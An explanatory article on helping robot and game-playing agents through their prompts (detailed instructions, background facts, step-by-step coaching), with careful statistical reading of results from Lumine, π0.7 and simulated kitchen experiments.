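# Improving agents through the prompt: detailed instructions, background knowledge and task decomposition without further training

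## What does it mean to help an agent through its prompt alone?

A language-conditioned agent chooses actions based on what it observes and an instruction in ordinary language. Examples include a robot that clears a table on request and a program that fills in web forms. When such an agent fails at a task, its developers often train it further by collecting more examples and adjusting the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. With fewer resources, they can instead leave the weights as they are and change only the text the agent receives. They might write a more detailed instruction, add facts about the environment, or split the task into steps. *Lumine* (2025) reports that, with such additions to its instructions, an agent ByteDance built to play the video game *Genshin Impact* completed tasks at which it had rarely or never succeeded before.

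### Policy, instruction and context

The part of the agent that chooses is its policy, the trained model that maps an observation and an instruction to an action. *Agentic Scene Policies* (2025) expresses this as a conditional probability. With the weights written in, it becomes

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ (for a robot, mainly its camera images), $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_t$ is the action and $\theta$ are the weights. Training determines $\theta$. At inference time, when people use the trained model, $\theta$ stays fixed, so they can change the model's behaviour only by changing an input.

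Suppose someone says "make toast" to a kitchen robot. The arm moves towards the counter, picks up a plate, puts it down again and gets no further. The person puts everything back and says "open the toaster oven", and the arm reaches for the oven door. The model's weights and the first camera image are the same in both runs, so any difference in the first movement comes from the instruction or from chance. After that, the runs also differ because each action changes what the camera shows next.

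The example is close to a real one. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a robot model from Physical Intelligence that toasted a bagel while a person coached it with a series of short commands. The company's robot data contained no episodes of that task, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. The team found that simply stating the goal would not work for long, unfamiliar tasks like this. The company's announcement of the model, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), has videos of a similar task with and without coaching. Given only the command "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better with step-by-step commands. The videos illustrate the effect but don't measure it, since the company chose which runs to show.

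The context is everything the model receives as input at a given step: the observation, the instruction, any documents, and the history of earlier steps. The prompt is the part of the context that people or software write to steer the model.

Changing the prompt can only work if the policy's output depends on it, and for some robot policies it hardly does. When each training scene is usually paired with one action, a policy can predict the action from the image alone. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy that received camera images but no instructions and succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary version with instructions. If rewording an instruction made no difference on a test like that, the result would be weak evidence about the wording.

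### Two families of agent

The first family is vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers make them by further training a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text, to output robot or game actions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the breakthrough to Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023. The π0.7 model has about five billion weights and plans 50 small movements at a time. It carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer plan, so on most of its developer's robots, new images and the current instruction take effect about every third of a second or every half second.

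Game agents can work the same way. The SIMA agent in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) takes in screen images and instructions and produces keyboard and mouse actions. Lumine follows the same pattern.

The second family consists of general language models, such as Claude or GPT, that act through a harness. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that a language model by itself only turns text into text, so it cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, files, memory and prompts. It sends the model the current state of the task, runs any tools called in the reply, returns the results, and repeats until the task ends. Such an agent also fits the definition of a policy if choosing a tool and its settings counts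 as an action.

The families overlap. In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) let general models control simulated robot arms without a VLA. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 49.8% of the subtasks across 22 long tasks.

The harness complicates comparisons between prompts because it also determines what the model sees, as *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. A fair comparison of two prompts therefore needs the same model and the same harness.

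### Three kinds of help

A detailed instruction describes the task and specifies where, how or with what the agent should do it. Background knowledge consists of facts or rules about the environment that the agent needs but the goal does not include. Decomposition divides the task into subtasks for the agent to carry out in order. The prompts for the toast might read as follows.

| Kind of help | Prompt |
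|---|---|
| None | "Make toast." |
| Detailed instruction | "Make toast from the half bagel on the cutting board, using the toaster oven beside the sink, and serve it on a plate from the overhead cabinet." |
| Background knowledge | "Make toast. The toaster oven heats only after someone turns its knob, and a bell rings when the toast is ready." |
| Decomposition | "Make toast. Open the oven, put the bagel in, close the oven, turn the knob, get a plate, take out the toast, put it on the plate." |

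The seven steps in the last row are the ones for which Ai and colleagues awarded points in their bagel task.

Each prompt leaves a different part of the work to the policy. The detailed instruction specifies which bread and appliance to use, but the policy still has to work out the order of the steps. The policy has to infer from the facts about the oven that it must turn the knob, and then do so at the right moment. The list of steps removes the need for both the planning and the inference, but it doesn't help when something unforeseen happens, such as the bagel falling on the floor.

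An agent can receive the whole list of subtasks at the start, as in the table, or one subtask at a time. The π0.7 model accepts the overall task along with the current subtask, which can come from a person or a second model. Besides dividing the task into steps, a live coach watches the robot, judges when a step is complete and decides what should follow, so a coached robot's success is partly due to the coach's judgement.

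Real prompts mix the three kinds. "Turn the knob on the right until the light comes on" gives a step, a place and a fact about the oven. If an agent fails with "make toast" but succeeds with that sentence, an experimenter can't tell which of the three made the difference without adding them separately.

### Skills and skill files

A skill is something the policy can already do reliably when someone asks for it directly. If the robot opens the oven nearly every time someone says "open the oven", opening the oven is one of its skills.

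A skill file is a written procedure, often with scripts, that a computer-using agent can load. Confusingly, these files are usually called "skills" too. Anthropic created the format, called Agent Skills, and published it as an open standard in December 2025. Its documentation describes a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions for a task. The folder can also contain scripts, reference material and templates. A skill file for toast might include the facts about the oven, the location of the plates and the seven steps, so it would combine all three kinds of help.

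Loading the file does not create the skill it describes. A robot whose gripper slips off the knob will still slip after loading a page on how to turn knobs into its context. Scripts are a partial exception. They give the agent a tool as well as an explanation, because the computer runs them and they can do work that the model could not have done itself.

### Fine-tuning, demonstrations and retries

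Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and it changes the weights. The same words can serve first as a prompt and later as training data. After coaching their robot, Ai and colleagues used the recorded commands to fine-tune a high-level policy, a model that issues the next command based on the scene. The robot then did the tasks without a coach about as well as it had with one. The later runs depended on fine-tuning, so only the coached runs count as help through the prompt, even though nobody had collected new recordings of arm movements for the later ones.

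Demonstrations placed in the context are harder to classify. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that examples in a prompt leave the weights unchanged, but a recording of a successful attempt contains far more information than an explanation does. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra go through one successful episode of a task, with every tool call and image, before it tried the task itself. Its average score on five tasks rose from 53.5% to 73.0%. The episode specified movements that had worked more precisely than an instruction like "put the bagel in the oven" does. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, also lists guidance in words and imitation from examples in the context as separate techniques, though it allows that a text prompt can encode a demonstration.

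More attempts can also raise a score with no change to the prompt. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, its probability of succeeding at least once in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.2$ and five tries, this is 67%. Real retries aren't independent, since the agent can see what went wrong and the scene may have changed. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's success on subtasks rose from 34% on the first try to 50% after five or more. A helped agent should therefore get no more tries, and no more time, than an unhelped one. Chain-of-thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action, differs from all of these in that the model itself adds to its context.

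### How to read the numbers

The success rate is the number of successful trials divided by the number of trials. Some experiments use a progress score instead, with points for each completed part of the task. On the bagel task, a robot that does everything except put the toast on the plate earns six points out of seven, or 86%, without completing the task. Progress scores show partial improvement that success rates don't, but the two are not interchangeable.

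A comparison of prompts also needs to use the same tasks for each prompt. In a small real-robot test in *RoboFollow* (2026), a policy succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 with new ones. But the new instructions also asked for different tasks, so the wording may not explain the gap. The simulated benchmark in *RoboLab* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping each task and scene the same and varying only how specific the instruction is. On this benchmark, π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, succeeded in 28.0% of trials with the default wording and in 15.3% with a vague one.

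That difference is 12.7 percentage points, one rate minus the other. A relative change divides the difference by the starting rate, so it depends on which rate comes first. In the same trials, π0.5's success rate fell 45% going from default to vague wording and rose 83% going the other way. Relative gains look especially large when the starting rate is low. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 tasks with one harness and 12% with another, a sixfold difference that amounts to five more tasks. If the starting rate is zero, the relative gain is undefined.

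To rank strong and weak policies together, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) uses a relative measure. It divides the gap between a policy's success rates under its best and worst wordings by its success rate under the default wording. A robot agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35.2% of the time under the default wording, and its relative gap was 2.6%, which corresponds to an absolute gap of slightly less than one percentage point.

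Authors do not always state whether a gain is relative or in percentage points. *Lumine* reports a "61% performance gain" from a round of training on instructions, with the largest improvement in combat, where the success rate doubled. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, doubling it adds at most 50 percentage points, so the 61% must be relative.

The number of trials matters too, and in this field it is often small. The Lumine experiments used five runs per task by default, so each run moved the success rate by 20 points. A zero-success task is one where the agent never succeeded in the trials run, though it may still be able to do the task. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five independent trials in a row about a third of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 45% will do so about one time in twenty.

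## Can a more detailed instruction rescue a task the agent always fails?

*Lumine* compares short and long instructions on four tasks in *Genshin Impact*. On three, the agent sometimes succeeded with the short instruction and succeeded more often with the long one. On the fourth, it failed all five runs with the short instruction and succeeded in one of five with the long one. The results suggest that the longer instructions helped, but that single success is the only evidence that they can rescue a task the agent always fails.

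### The agent and its benchmark

The agent, also called Lumine, is a model with seven billion weights that ByteDance built by further training Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model. Five times a second, it receives an image of the screen and writes a line of text specifying a mouse movement and six groups of key presses, each lasting 33 milliseconds. It learned first from 1,731 hours of recorded human play without instructions, then from 200 hours of play with instructions.

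The case study used a version of the agent that sees only the current image. It has no record of its earlier actions, so on a task with several steps it has to infer its progress from the screen. It also chooses actions partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can go differently.

The benchmark has 141 tasks of four types: collecting items, fighting, talking to characters and solving puzzles. Each run starts at a predefined location, and a person judges whether the agent succeeded. The team doesn't report a separate number of runs for the case study, so the default of five presumably applies. The single-image version succeeded more than 80% of the time in each of the four categories of simple tasks.

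These are the four pairs of instructions, translated from Chinese and slightly shortened.

| Short instruction | Success | Long instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the Anemoculus floating in the air. | 20% | Climb the stone pillar on the right, and from the top collect the blue Anemoculus in the air to the left. | 100% |
| Collect the Anemoculus floating on the water ahead. | 0% | Switch to Kaeya, keep using his Elemental Skill to freeze the water, and collect the Anemoculus ahead. | 20% |
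| Collect iron ore. | 40% | Hit the iron ore and pick up the ore that drops. | 100% |
| Collect the chest inside the wind barrier. | 40% | Gather the wind seeds to start a wind current, go inside the barrier and open the chest. | 80% |

An Anemoculus is a collectible item, and Kaeya is one of the four characters the agent can switch between. For the Anemoculus in the air, the long instruction adds a route, the order of two steps, the item's colour and the side it is on. For the one on the water, it adds the game mechanic that Kaeya's skill turns water into ice that a character can walk on.

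The two iron ore instructions differ the least. The Chinese noun is the same in both versions, but "collect" becomes "hit" and then "pick up". The ore drops only after someone hits it, so the short instruction leaves out the first step. The detailed chest instruction adds a mechanic and an order of steps, and it corrects a verb, since players open chests rather than collect them.

Because each long instruction changes several things at once, the case study can't show which change mattered. The route up the pillar may have made the difference, or the agent may have found the item more easily once it had the colour and the side. The second explanation is plausible because, in the team's analysis of failures across the benchmark, nearly half came from problems in understanding images and text. Agents often failed to spot the target, then turned so far looking for it that it left the screen.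 But the team also described agents that ignored details such as "the flower on the left". To separate the effects of the route, the colour and the side, an experimenter would have to test all eight combinations of including or omitting them.

Memory might also have fixed some of these failures. Across the benchmark, a version of Lumine that kept the last ten images did clearly better at collecting and puzzles than the single-image version. The team did not report how the ten-image version did with the short instructions from the case study.

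The water task improved least, although its long instruction gives the whole method. The agent still has to freeze the surface repeatedly while crossing it, and Lumine also had trouble with control elsewhere, as in its fights with a flying enemy.

### What five runs can show

After five failures in a row, the usual upper bound on the true success rate is about 45%, the value of $p$ at which five straight failures have a probability of 5%:

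$$(1-p)^5 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warned against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from a few failures that an agent cannot do the task.

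More failures lower the bound slowly and never bring it to zero. It is 26% after ten failures in a row, 14% after 20, 6% after 50 and 3% after 100. The formula can also be used to plan how many trials to run. Ruling out a true success rate of 10% or more takes 29 straight failures, and ruling out 5% or more takes 59.

The single success with the long instruction on the water task is just as hard to interpret. If the true success rate were 10% with either wording, the agent would fail all five runs with the short instruction and succeed at least once with the long one about 24% of the time.

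Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two success rates when there are few runs. It starts from the assumption that the wording makes no difference. For the Anemoculus in the air, the agent succeeded in six of ten runs: one with the short instruction and five with the long one. If the wording made no difference, any six of the ten runs were equally likely to be the successful ones, and there are 210 ways to choose six from ten. In five of these, all the runs with the long instruction succeed, along with one of the others. In another five, the imbalance is equally large in the opposite direction. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this uneven, is therefore

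$$p = \frac{\binom{5}{1}\binom{5}{5} + \binom{5}{5}\binom{5}{1}}{\binom{10}{6}} = \frac{5+5}{210} \approx 0.048$$

This p-value is just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the p-values for the other three pairs are well above it. On the water task it is 1.0, because only one of the ten runs succeeded and that success had to fall on one side of the pair or the other.

| Task | Short | Long | Fisher's p (two-sided) | Probability that the long instruction is better |
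|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemoculus in the air | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.05 | 99% |
| Anemoculus on the water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1.0 | 77% |
| Iron ore | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.17 | 97% |
| Chest in the wind barrier | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.52 | 88% |

The last column applies a Bayesian method that *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) uses to compare robot policies. It treats every success rate as equally plausible beforehand and updates on the results. In that guide's example, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, which left an 11% probability that the second was better. The method favours Lumine's long instructions more than Fisher's test does, but the probability that they help on the water task is still not far from 50%.

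Five runs per wording would miss many real effects. If an agent fails all five runs with the original instruction, it must succeed in at least four of five with the new one for the p-value to fall below 0.05. An instruction that raised the true success rate from 0% to 60% would usually produce fewer than four successes.

The four tasks together provide stronger evidence than any one of them. The agent succeeded in 5 of 20 runs with the short instructions and in 15 of 20 with the long ones. A version of Fisher's test that compares short and long instructions within each task and then combines the results gives a p-value of about 0.001. If the four tasks were a fair sample, this would be good evidence that longer instructions help in general. It would not be good evidence that they rescue tasks with a true success rate of zero.

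### How the choice of tasks affects the result

The four pairs in *Lumine* are probably not a fair sample. *Lumine* presents them as a case study and doesn't explain how the team selected them. Selection alone can create an apparent effect. Suppose someone tries two wordings on 141 tasks, and the agent's true success rate is 50% on every task with either wording. With five runs per wording, chance alone will produce a gain of 60 points or more on about eight tasks. A table of the best four would look as impressive as Lumine's. There is no sign that the team searched in this way, but the p-value of 0.001 is valid only if the results played no part in the choice.

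Picking tasks because the agent did badly on them causes a related problem. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task fails five runs in a row about 17% of the time. If an experimenter collects such tasks and runs them again with the same prompt, the agent will succeed on about 30% of the new runs. To avoid attributing this improvement to the new wording, the experimenter has to rerun the old instruction alongside the new one and exclude the runs used to pick the tasks.

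The four long instructions are the benchmark's standard ones for these tasks, so the case study supports the claim that removing information lowers success as much as the claim that adding information raises it. It also follows that Lumine's benchmark scores already include the help from detailed instructions, at least on these tasks.

### What a stronger test needs

A stronger test would begin every run in the same state. Lumine's predefined locations only partly do this. *Genshin Impact* is an online game that gives outsiders no access to its internal state, so an experimenter can't save a moment and restore it exactly. When the Lumine team replayed recorded key presses to check its data, the game usually matched the original for a few seconds but drifted over more than ten seconds. In a simulator, an experimenter can run both wordings from the same scene with the same random seed and compare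 the results in pairs, so that easy and hard scenes affect both wordings equally.

It would also need many more runs. If the long instruction raised the true success rate on the water task from 0% to 20%, about 40 runs of each wording would give a better than 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Smaller differences require far more runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, and notes that robot trials may be correlated if they share a setup or an operator. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task, because ten leave an uncertainty of about plus or minus 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%.

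Some teams already work on this scale. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a Toyota Research Institute group that ran 50 trials per task, policy and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. The trials were blind, and the policies ran in random order. Lumine's short tasks take ten seconds to several minutes, so 80 runs of one would take between a quarter of an hour and several hours, plus the time to reset the game.

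The experiment also needs a paraphrase control, which rewords the short instruction without adding information, because more runs would not show why the longer instruction helped. Wording alone can greatly change the success rate. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested π0.5 on simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 runs per wording. The model succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, only the verb changed, and the model succeeded 100% of the time with "fire up the stove" and 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". Calling an eggplant purple in the instruction raised the success rate of an older model, π0, by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

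Lumine's long instructions also change verbs and add a colour. The verb "hit" gives the agent information about iron ore, but without a paraphrase control we can't tell how much of the gain from 40% to 100% comes from that information and how much from the model simply handling that verb better.

Watts and Cui searched for the best wording of each task for π0 on 18 scene layouts, then measured the winning wordings again, including on six layouts not used in the search. The gain was the same on those six, so it was not due to lucky selection.

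The other control is wrong advice, an instruction as long and specific as the helpful one but with a false detail, such as a character who cannot freeze water. If wrong advice works as well as right advice, its content isn't what helped. This can happen when a policy's actions hardly depend on the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the robot models it tested tended to ignore instructions completely. But in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), random sentences lowered the success of all four robot policies tested, while replacing a noun generally did less damage. Experimenters therefore have to check each agent separately.

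They should compare wrong advice with a paraphrase as well as with the original instruction, because unfamiliar wording can itself do harm. *Colosseum V2* (2026) measured this for a two-armed version of π0.5. Paraphrased instructions reduced its success rate by 64% relative to the original wording, empty ones by 72%, instructions for a different task by 88% and random English words by 91%. Someone who tested only the instructions for a different task might attribute the whole 88% drop to their content, even though paraphrasing alone caused a 64% drop.

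*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested next-step instructions in a simulated robot experiment that combined restored starting states, repeated runs with matched seeds and both controls.

### Did later training supply the missing details?

After the instruction training, Lumine's developers trained the model to write guidance for itself. For the training data, experienced players annotated 15 hours of play with about 15,000 short thoughts on what had just happened, what the screen showed and what to do next. When the resulting agent writes a thought, the thought replaces the instruction in its prompt until the agent writes another. In principle, the agent could therefore turn "collect iron ore" into "hit the iron ore" without outside help.

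*Lumine* reports no results for the reasoning version on the four tasks, so we don't know whether it does so there. The team instead tested it on the game's main storyline, with only a general instruction to complete the storyline mission. They divided the first act into five parts and ran each three times. The single-image version succeeded in 1 of 15 runs before the reasoning training and 8 of 15 after it. A version that remembered up to 20 recent images succeeded in 10 runs before the training and 14 after it.

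These gains don't show that the agent can work out missing game mechanics. The team attributes them mainly to better focus. Without written thoughts, puzzles and enemies along the way often distracted the agent, and it lost track of the mission. Evidence on mechanics is mixed. In a later act, the agent correctly reasoned that it should wait for a stone platform to move. The platform was similar to one in its reasoning data but appeared in a different setting. The team found the agent's reasoning less reliable with unfamiliar mechanisms, such as a wall of wind. A very similar obstacle surrounds the chest in the case study.

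## Why does naming the next step help an agent that already has the skill?

After its reasoning training, Lumine got further in the game's storyline mainly because its written thoughts kept it on the mission. This suggests that an agent can stop partway through a task even when it can do every part, because nothing in its input identifies the next one. If so, a next-step instruction, which names only the subtask to do now, should get it moving again. Robot researchers have tested this in simulation and tried it on real robots. In simulation, naming the right next step made a stalled policy several times more likely to progress, although most stalls continued.

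### How a goal can fail to call up a skill

Robot policies of this kind learn mostly by imitation. Their training data pairs recorded movements with camera images and a short text label. In recordings labeled "turn on the burner", the robot is nearly always reaching for a knob or turning it, so the text narrows down what to do. The label "warm the croissant" covers picking up the croissant, carrying it and turning the knob, so the policy has to work out from the images which comes next.

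A simplified formula separates the two jobs. If a task has the goal $g$ and the steps $v_1, \dots, v_m$, the policy's behaviour under the goal is roughly a mixture of its behaviours under the steps:

$$\pi(a \mid o, g) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k(o, g)\, \pi(a \mid o, v_k)$$

The weight $w_k$ is the share that step $k$ gets in the current scene. No policy calculates this sum explicitly, and a real policy can also do things that belong to no step, such as hover over the table. But the formula shows two ways a policy can fail. If the weight falls on a step that is already complete, the problem is a missing step, and replacing $g$ with the right $v_k$ fixes it. If the policy moves poorly even under the right $v_k$, the problem is a missing skill, and naming the step does not help.

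### Restarting stalled robots

Tao and colleagues tested next-step instructions in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark with single-skill tasks, such as opening a cabinet, and composite tasks that chain several skills. They used two publicly released policies. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a VLA, and OpenWAM is a world action model, which predicts upcoming video frames along with its actions. On the single-skill tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 86.2% of episodes and OpenWAM in 79.2%.

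On composite tasks, both policies often stopped making progress. In one recurring case, the robot reached the right object but did nothing with it. The team counted a policy as stalled when no subgoal had changed status for 320 simulation steps, and saved 500 stalled states from failed runs on 15 tasks. They then restored each state and ran the same policy from it six times under each instruction, with matched random seeds.

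With the original goal, 97% of the continuations made no further progress within another 320 steps. For comparison, a program that could read the simulator's internal state gave the policy the first unfinished step. The team calls this program the oracle, and it sets an upper bound on what a coach could achieve by choosing steps correctly. With the oracle's instruction, the policies completed the next subgoal 4.6 times as often, a gain of 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 17.6). These two figures determine the underlying rates. If $b$ is the completion rate with the original goal, in percent, then

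$$4.6\,b - b = 10.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \approx 2.9$$

Completion therefore rose from about 3% to about 13%. It rose by a factor of 4.2 for OpenWAM and 6.4 for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Success on the whole task within 640 steps rose by a smaller factor, 2.3.

In one task, the robot's goal is to put a croissant in a pan and then turn on the stove to warm it. The next-step instructions are to move the croissant from the plate to the pan and to turn on the front right burner. The goal already lists both steps in order, so each next-step instruction helps partly by leaving out the other step. The second instruction also specifies which burner to use, so the policy gets more detail as well as a subtask.

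In a control on 228 of the stalled states, paraphrasing the goal had no clear effect on subgoal completion (a gain of 1.3 points, interval −0.2 to 3.0). Naming the correct next step raised completion by 9.4 points more than the paraphrase did (3.3 to 18.2). A second control named a wrong step in the same short format as the correct one. This reduced task success below its level with the original goal, so format alone can't explain the gain.

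A simulator's internal state, which the oracle relies on, isn't available in a real kitchen, so the team replaced the oracle with Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model used without further training. Before each new chunk of movements, the model received the goal, three camera views and a list of the task's steps. It chose the first unfinished step, or kept the goal if every step was complete. On the 261 states where the team tried every source of instructions, the model recovered 91% of the oracle's gain with images and all of it with a text description of the scene instead. The model only had to track progress, because the list already divided the task and worded the steps.

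### Why most stalls remained

In about 87 of 100 continuations, the policy received the right step but did not complete it in time. Tao and colleagues conclude that the policies had the skills and lacked only the next step, but these results directly support that conclusion for only a minority of stalls. A policy that completes about 80% of single-skill tasks should complete far more than 13% of requested steps if the two situations are alike.

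The single-skill tests probably don't match the conditions in which a robot stalls. They start from a fresh scene, whereas a stalled robot may have its arm in an awkward position or an object out of reach. The steps on which policies stall may also be harder than the average single-skill task. Time played some part too, since the gap between the two instructions was still widening after 640 steps.

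The oracle's instruction helped most, with a ratio of 6.3, when the policy had stalled before completing any subgoal. This fits the explanation about awkward positions, because those scenes are probably the most like a fresh start. The evidence is weak, though, since a lower starting rate could also produce a higher ratio.

The policy $\pi(a \mid o, v_k)$ depends on the observation $o$ as well as on the step $v_k$, so it can have a skill in most scenes and lack it in the one where it is stuck. Because the success rate on single-skill tasks is an average over fresh scenes, we can't use it to tell whether the policy would succeed from a particular stalled state.

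### Constant coaching lowered overall success

Coaching a stalled policy carries little risk, because the policy would almost certainly have failed anyway. Coaching can do more damage to a policy that is on its way to succeeding. Tao and colleagues also ran OpenWAM on 18 composite tasks in 20 unfamiliar kitchens, three times each, for 1,080 episodes in all. It succeeded in 47.4% of episodes alone and in 41.9% with the image-based coach active throughout. Yet with the coach, it completed 28.7% of the episodes it had failed alone.

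The team pairs its comparisons by episode, so these three percentages are enough to estimate how many episodes had each combination of outcomes.

| | Succeeded with coach | Failed with coach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded alone | 290 | 222 | 512 |
| Failed alone | 163 | 405 | 568 |
| Total | 453 | 627 | 1,080 |

With the coach, the policy gained 163 successes but lost 222, or 43% of those it had achieved alone. The team says the coach "also redirects episodes the policy would have completed", but doesn't explain how this happens.

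One possibility is that the coach makes mistakes. It chooses an instruction about 43 times per episode, and a wrong choice can send the arm to the wrong object. Even if it were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, about a third of episodes would contain at least one mistake. A correct step may also disrupt a policy that was doing well with the original goal, because the step replaces the goal in the prompt and leaves the policy with no information about the rest of the task.

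The runs that the team collected for later training make the second possibility more plausible. The policy started from 1,800 states with and without a coach, and it succeeded 694 times with the coach and 794 times without. About a third of the coached successes came from states where the policy failed alone. If the team ran each state once in each condition, the coached policy again failed in about two in five of the states where it had succeeded alone. The coach in these runs apparently read a text description of the scene, and the text-reading coach had matched the oracle on stalled states. Misread images therefore don't seem to be the main cause of the losses.

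Some of the 222 losses and 163 gains would have occurred without any coach, because chance affects the outcome of a run. A second uncoached run would help estimate how many, but the team does not report one. These chance changes don't bias the overall fall of 5.5 points, though the fall may depend on the choice of tasks. If all 1,080 episodes were independent, an imbalance of 222 to 163 would have a p-value of about 0.003, but the episodes come from only 18 tasks. The team gives no interval for this difference. Its intervals for other differences, which allow for variation between tasks, extend three to nine points in each direction, so constant coaching might not lower success on a different set of tasks.

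An obvious remedy is to coach only after the policy stalls. Tao and colleagues don't report trying this on whole episodes. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) tested the related idea of deciding before each run whether to coach at all. They trained a small vision-language model to give instructions to π0.5, whose weights stayed fixed, and a second component to estimate, from the task and the first camera image, whether those instructions would work better than the original instruction.

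In 10,000 simulated runs, π0.5 succeeded 70.93% of the time when the coach was always active. Success rose to 74.96% when the system used the coach only if it predicted no loss. A stricter threshold, set so that the system would coach in at most 10% of the cases where coaching does harm, raised success to 75.96%. The share of those cases in which the system coached fell from 38.92% to 9.31%, and it still coached in most of the cases where coaching helps. The 10% limit is guaranteed only for situations like those used to set the threshold.

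Jeong and colleagues also compared instructions that changed with the scene against a single improved wording that stayed fixed throughout the run. With the decision component in use, the success rate was 75.0% with changing instructions and 71.3% with the fixed one. In a demonstration on a real robot, a person took a green cube back out of the correct basket after the robot had placed it there. Without coaching, π0.5 picked up the cube again and put it in the wrong basket. With coaching, it received a new instruction naming the correct basket and recovered. A coach that watches the scene can therefore respond to changes during the run, which no rewording at the start can do.

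### Coaching a robot through unfamiliar kitchen tasks

The people who coached π0.7 were also watching the scene. Ai and colleagues used three tasks that had no episodes in the company's robot data. The robot had to toast a bagel, load a sweet potato into an air fryer, and empty eight fake fries from an air fryer onto a plate. The tasks could take up to five minutes. A person guided the robot with spoken commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

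The results are progress scores. Loading the air fryer earned up to four points, one each for opening it, picking up the potato, placing it inside and closing it. Unloading earned up to two, and the bagel task had the seven steps described earlier. With coaching, π0.7 scored far higher than the company's previous models, π0.5 and π0.6, which did very poorly with the same kind of coaching. Ai and colleagues think this is because π0.7 responds better to instructions.

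This comparison shows that some models are easier to coach than others. It does not measure how much coaching adds, because every model had a coach and the team gives no score for the goal alone. The simulated experiment therefore remains the better evidence on the size of the effect.

Scores rose further when π0.7 also received subgoal images, which are generated pictures of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. A second model with 14 billion weights produces them from the current camera images and the coach's command. It makes a new set whenever the command changes or four seconds have passed. The images can supply details that a command leaves out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle when the command is "Open the fridge door". The subgoal images therefore gave the robot more than the next step, and part of its improvement came from what the second model had learned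 from web images and videos.

It's unclear how new these tasks were. After a long search of the training data, Ai and colleagues found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some related recordings in DROID, a public robot dataset. They acknowledge that with so much data they can't be sure which tasks the model has never seen, because a related skill may appear under a different label or as part of another task. This weakens the claim that π0.7 can do entirely new things. It weakens the claim about coaching less, because coaching is supposed to work by calling up skills that the policy learned elsewhere.

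The wording of the coaching also mattered. Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, told TechCrunch that in an early air fryer experiment the robot succeeded 5% of the time, and that after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task, it succeeded 95% of the time (the interview also appears in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*). Shi blamed the initial failures on the team's prompts rather than on the model. A change that large is unlikely to be luck if the team ran even a moderate number of trials, but the article doesn't give the number. It doesn't give the two explanations either, so we can't tell whether the team added steps, facts about the air fryer or just more familiar words.

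### Training that makes a policy coachable

Many robot policies have had little chance to learn to follow instructions that name a single step. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the labels in robot datasets. A recording labeled "wipe the table with the towel on the left" also contains examples of reaching for a towel, gripping it and moving left, but no text names those movements, so the policy may learn to make them without learning to make them on request.

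The team therefore wrote new labels for existing recordings. They started with about 38,000 task labels in Bridge, a public dataset of a small robot arm, and used several AI models to locate objects, track the gripper and split each recording into subtasks. The model that split the recordings then described each subtask in several ways. This produced 206,000 subtasks and nearly two million commands. Some commands named a subtask ("reach for the carrot") or a simple motion ("move left"), while others gave image coordinates for an object or for the gripper's path. During training, the policy received randomly chosen commands in place of the usual task label, so it learned to link the same movements to many kinds of text.

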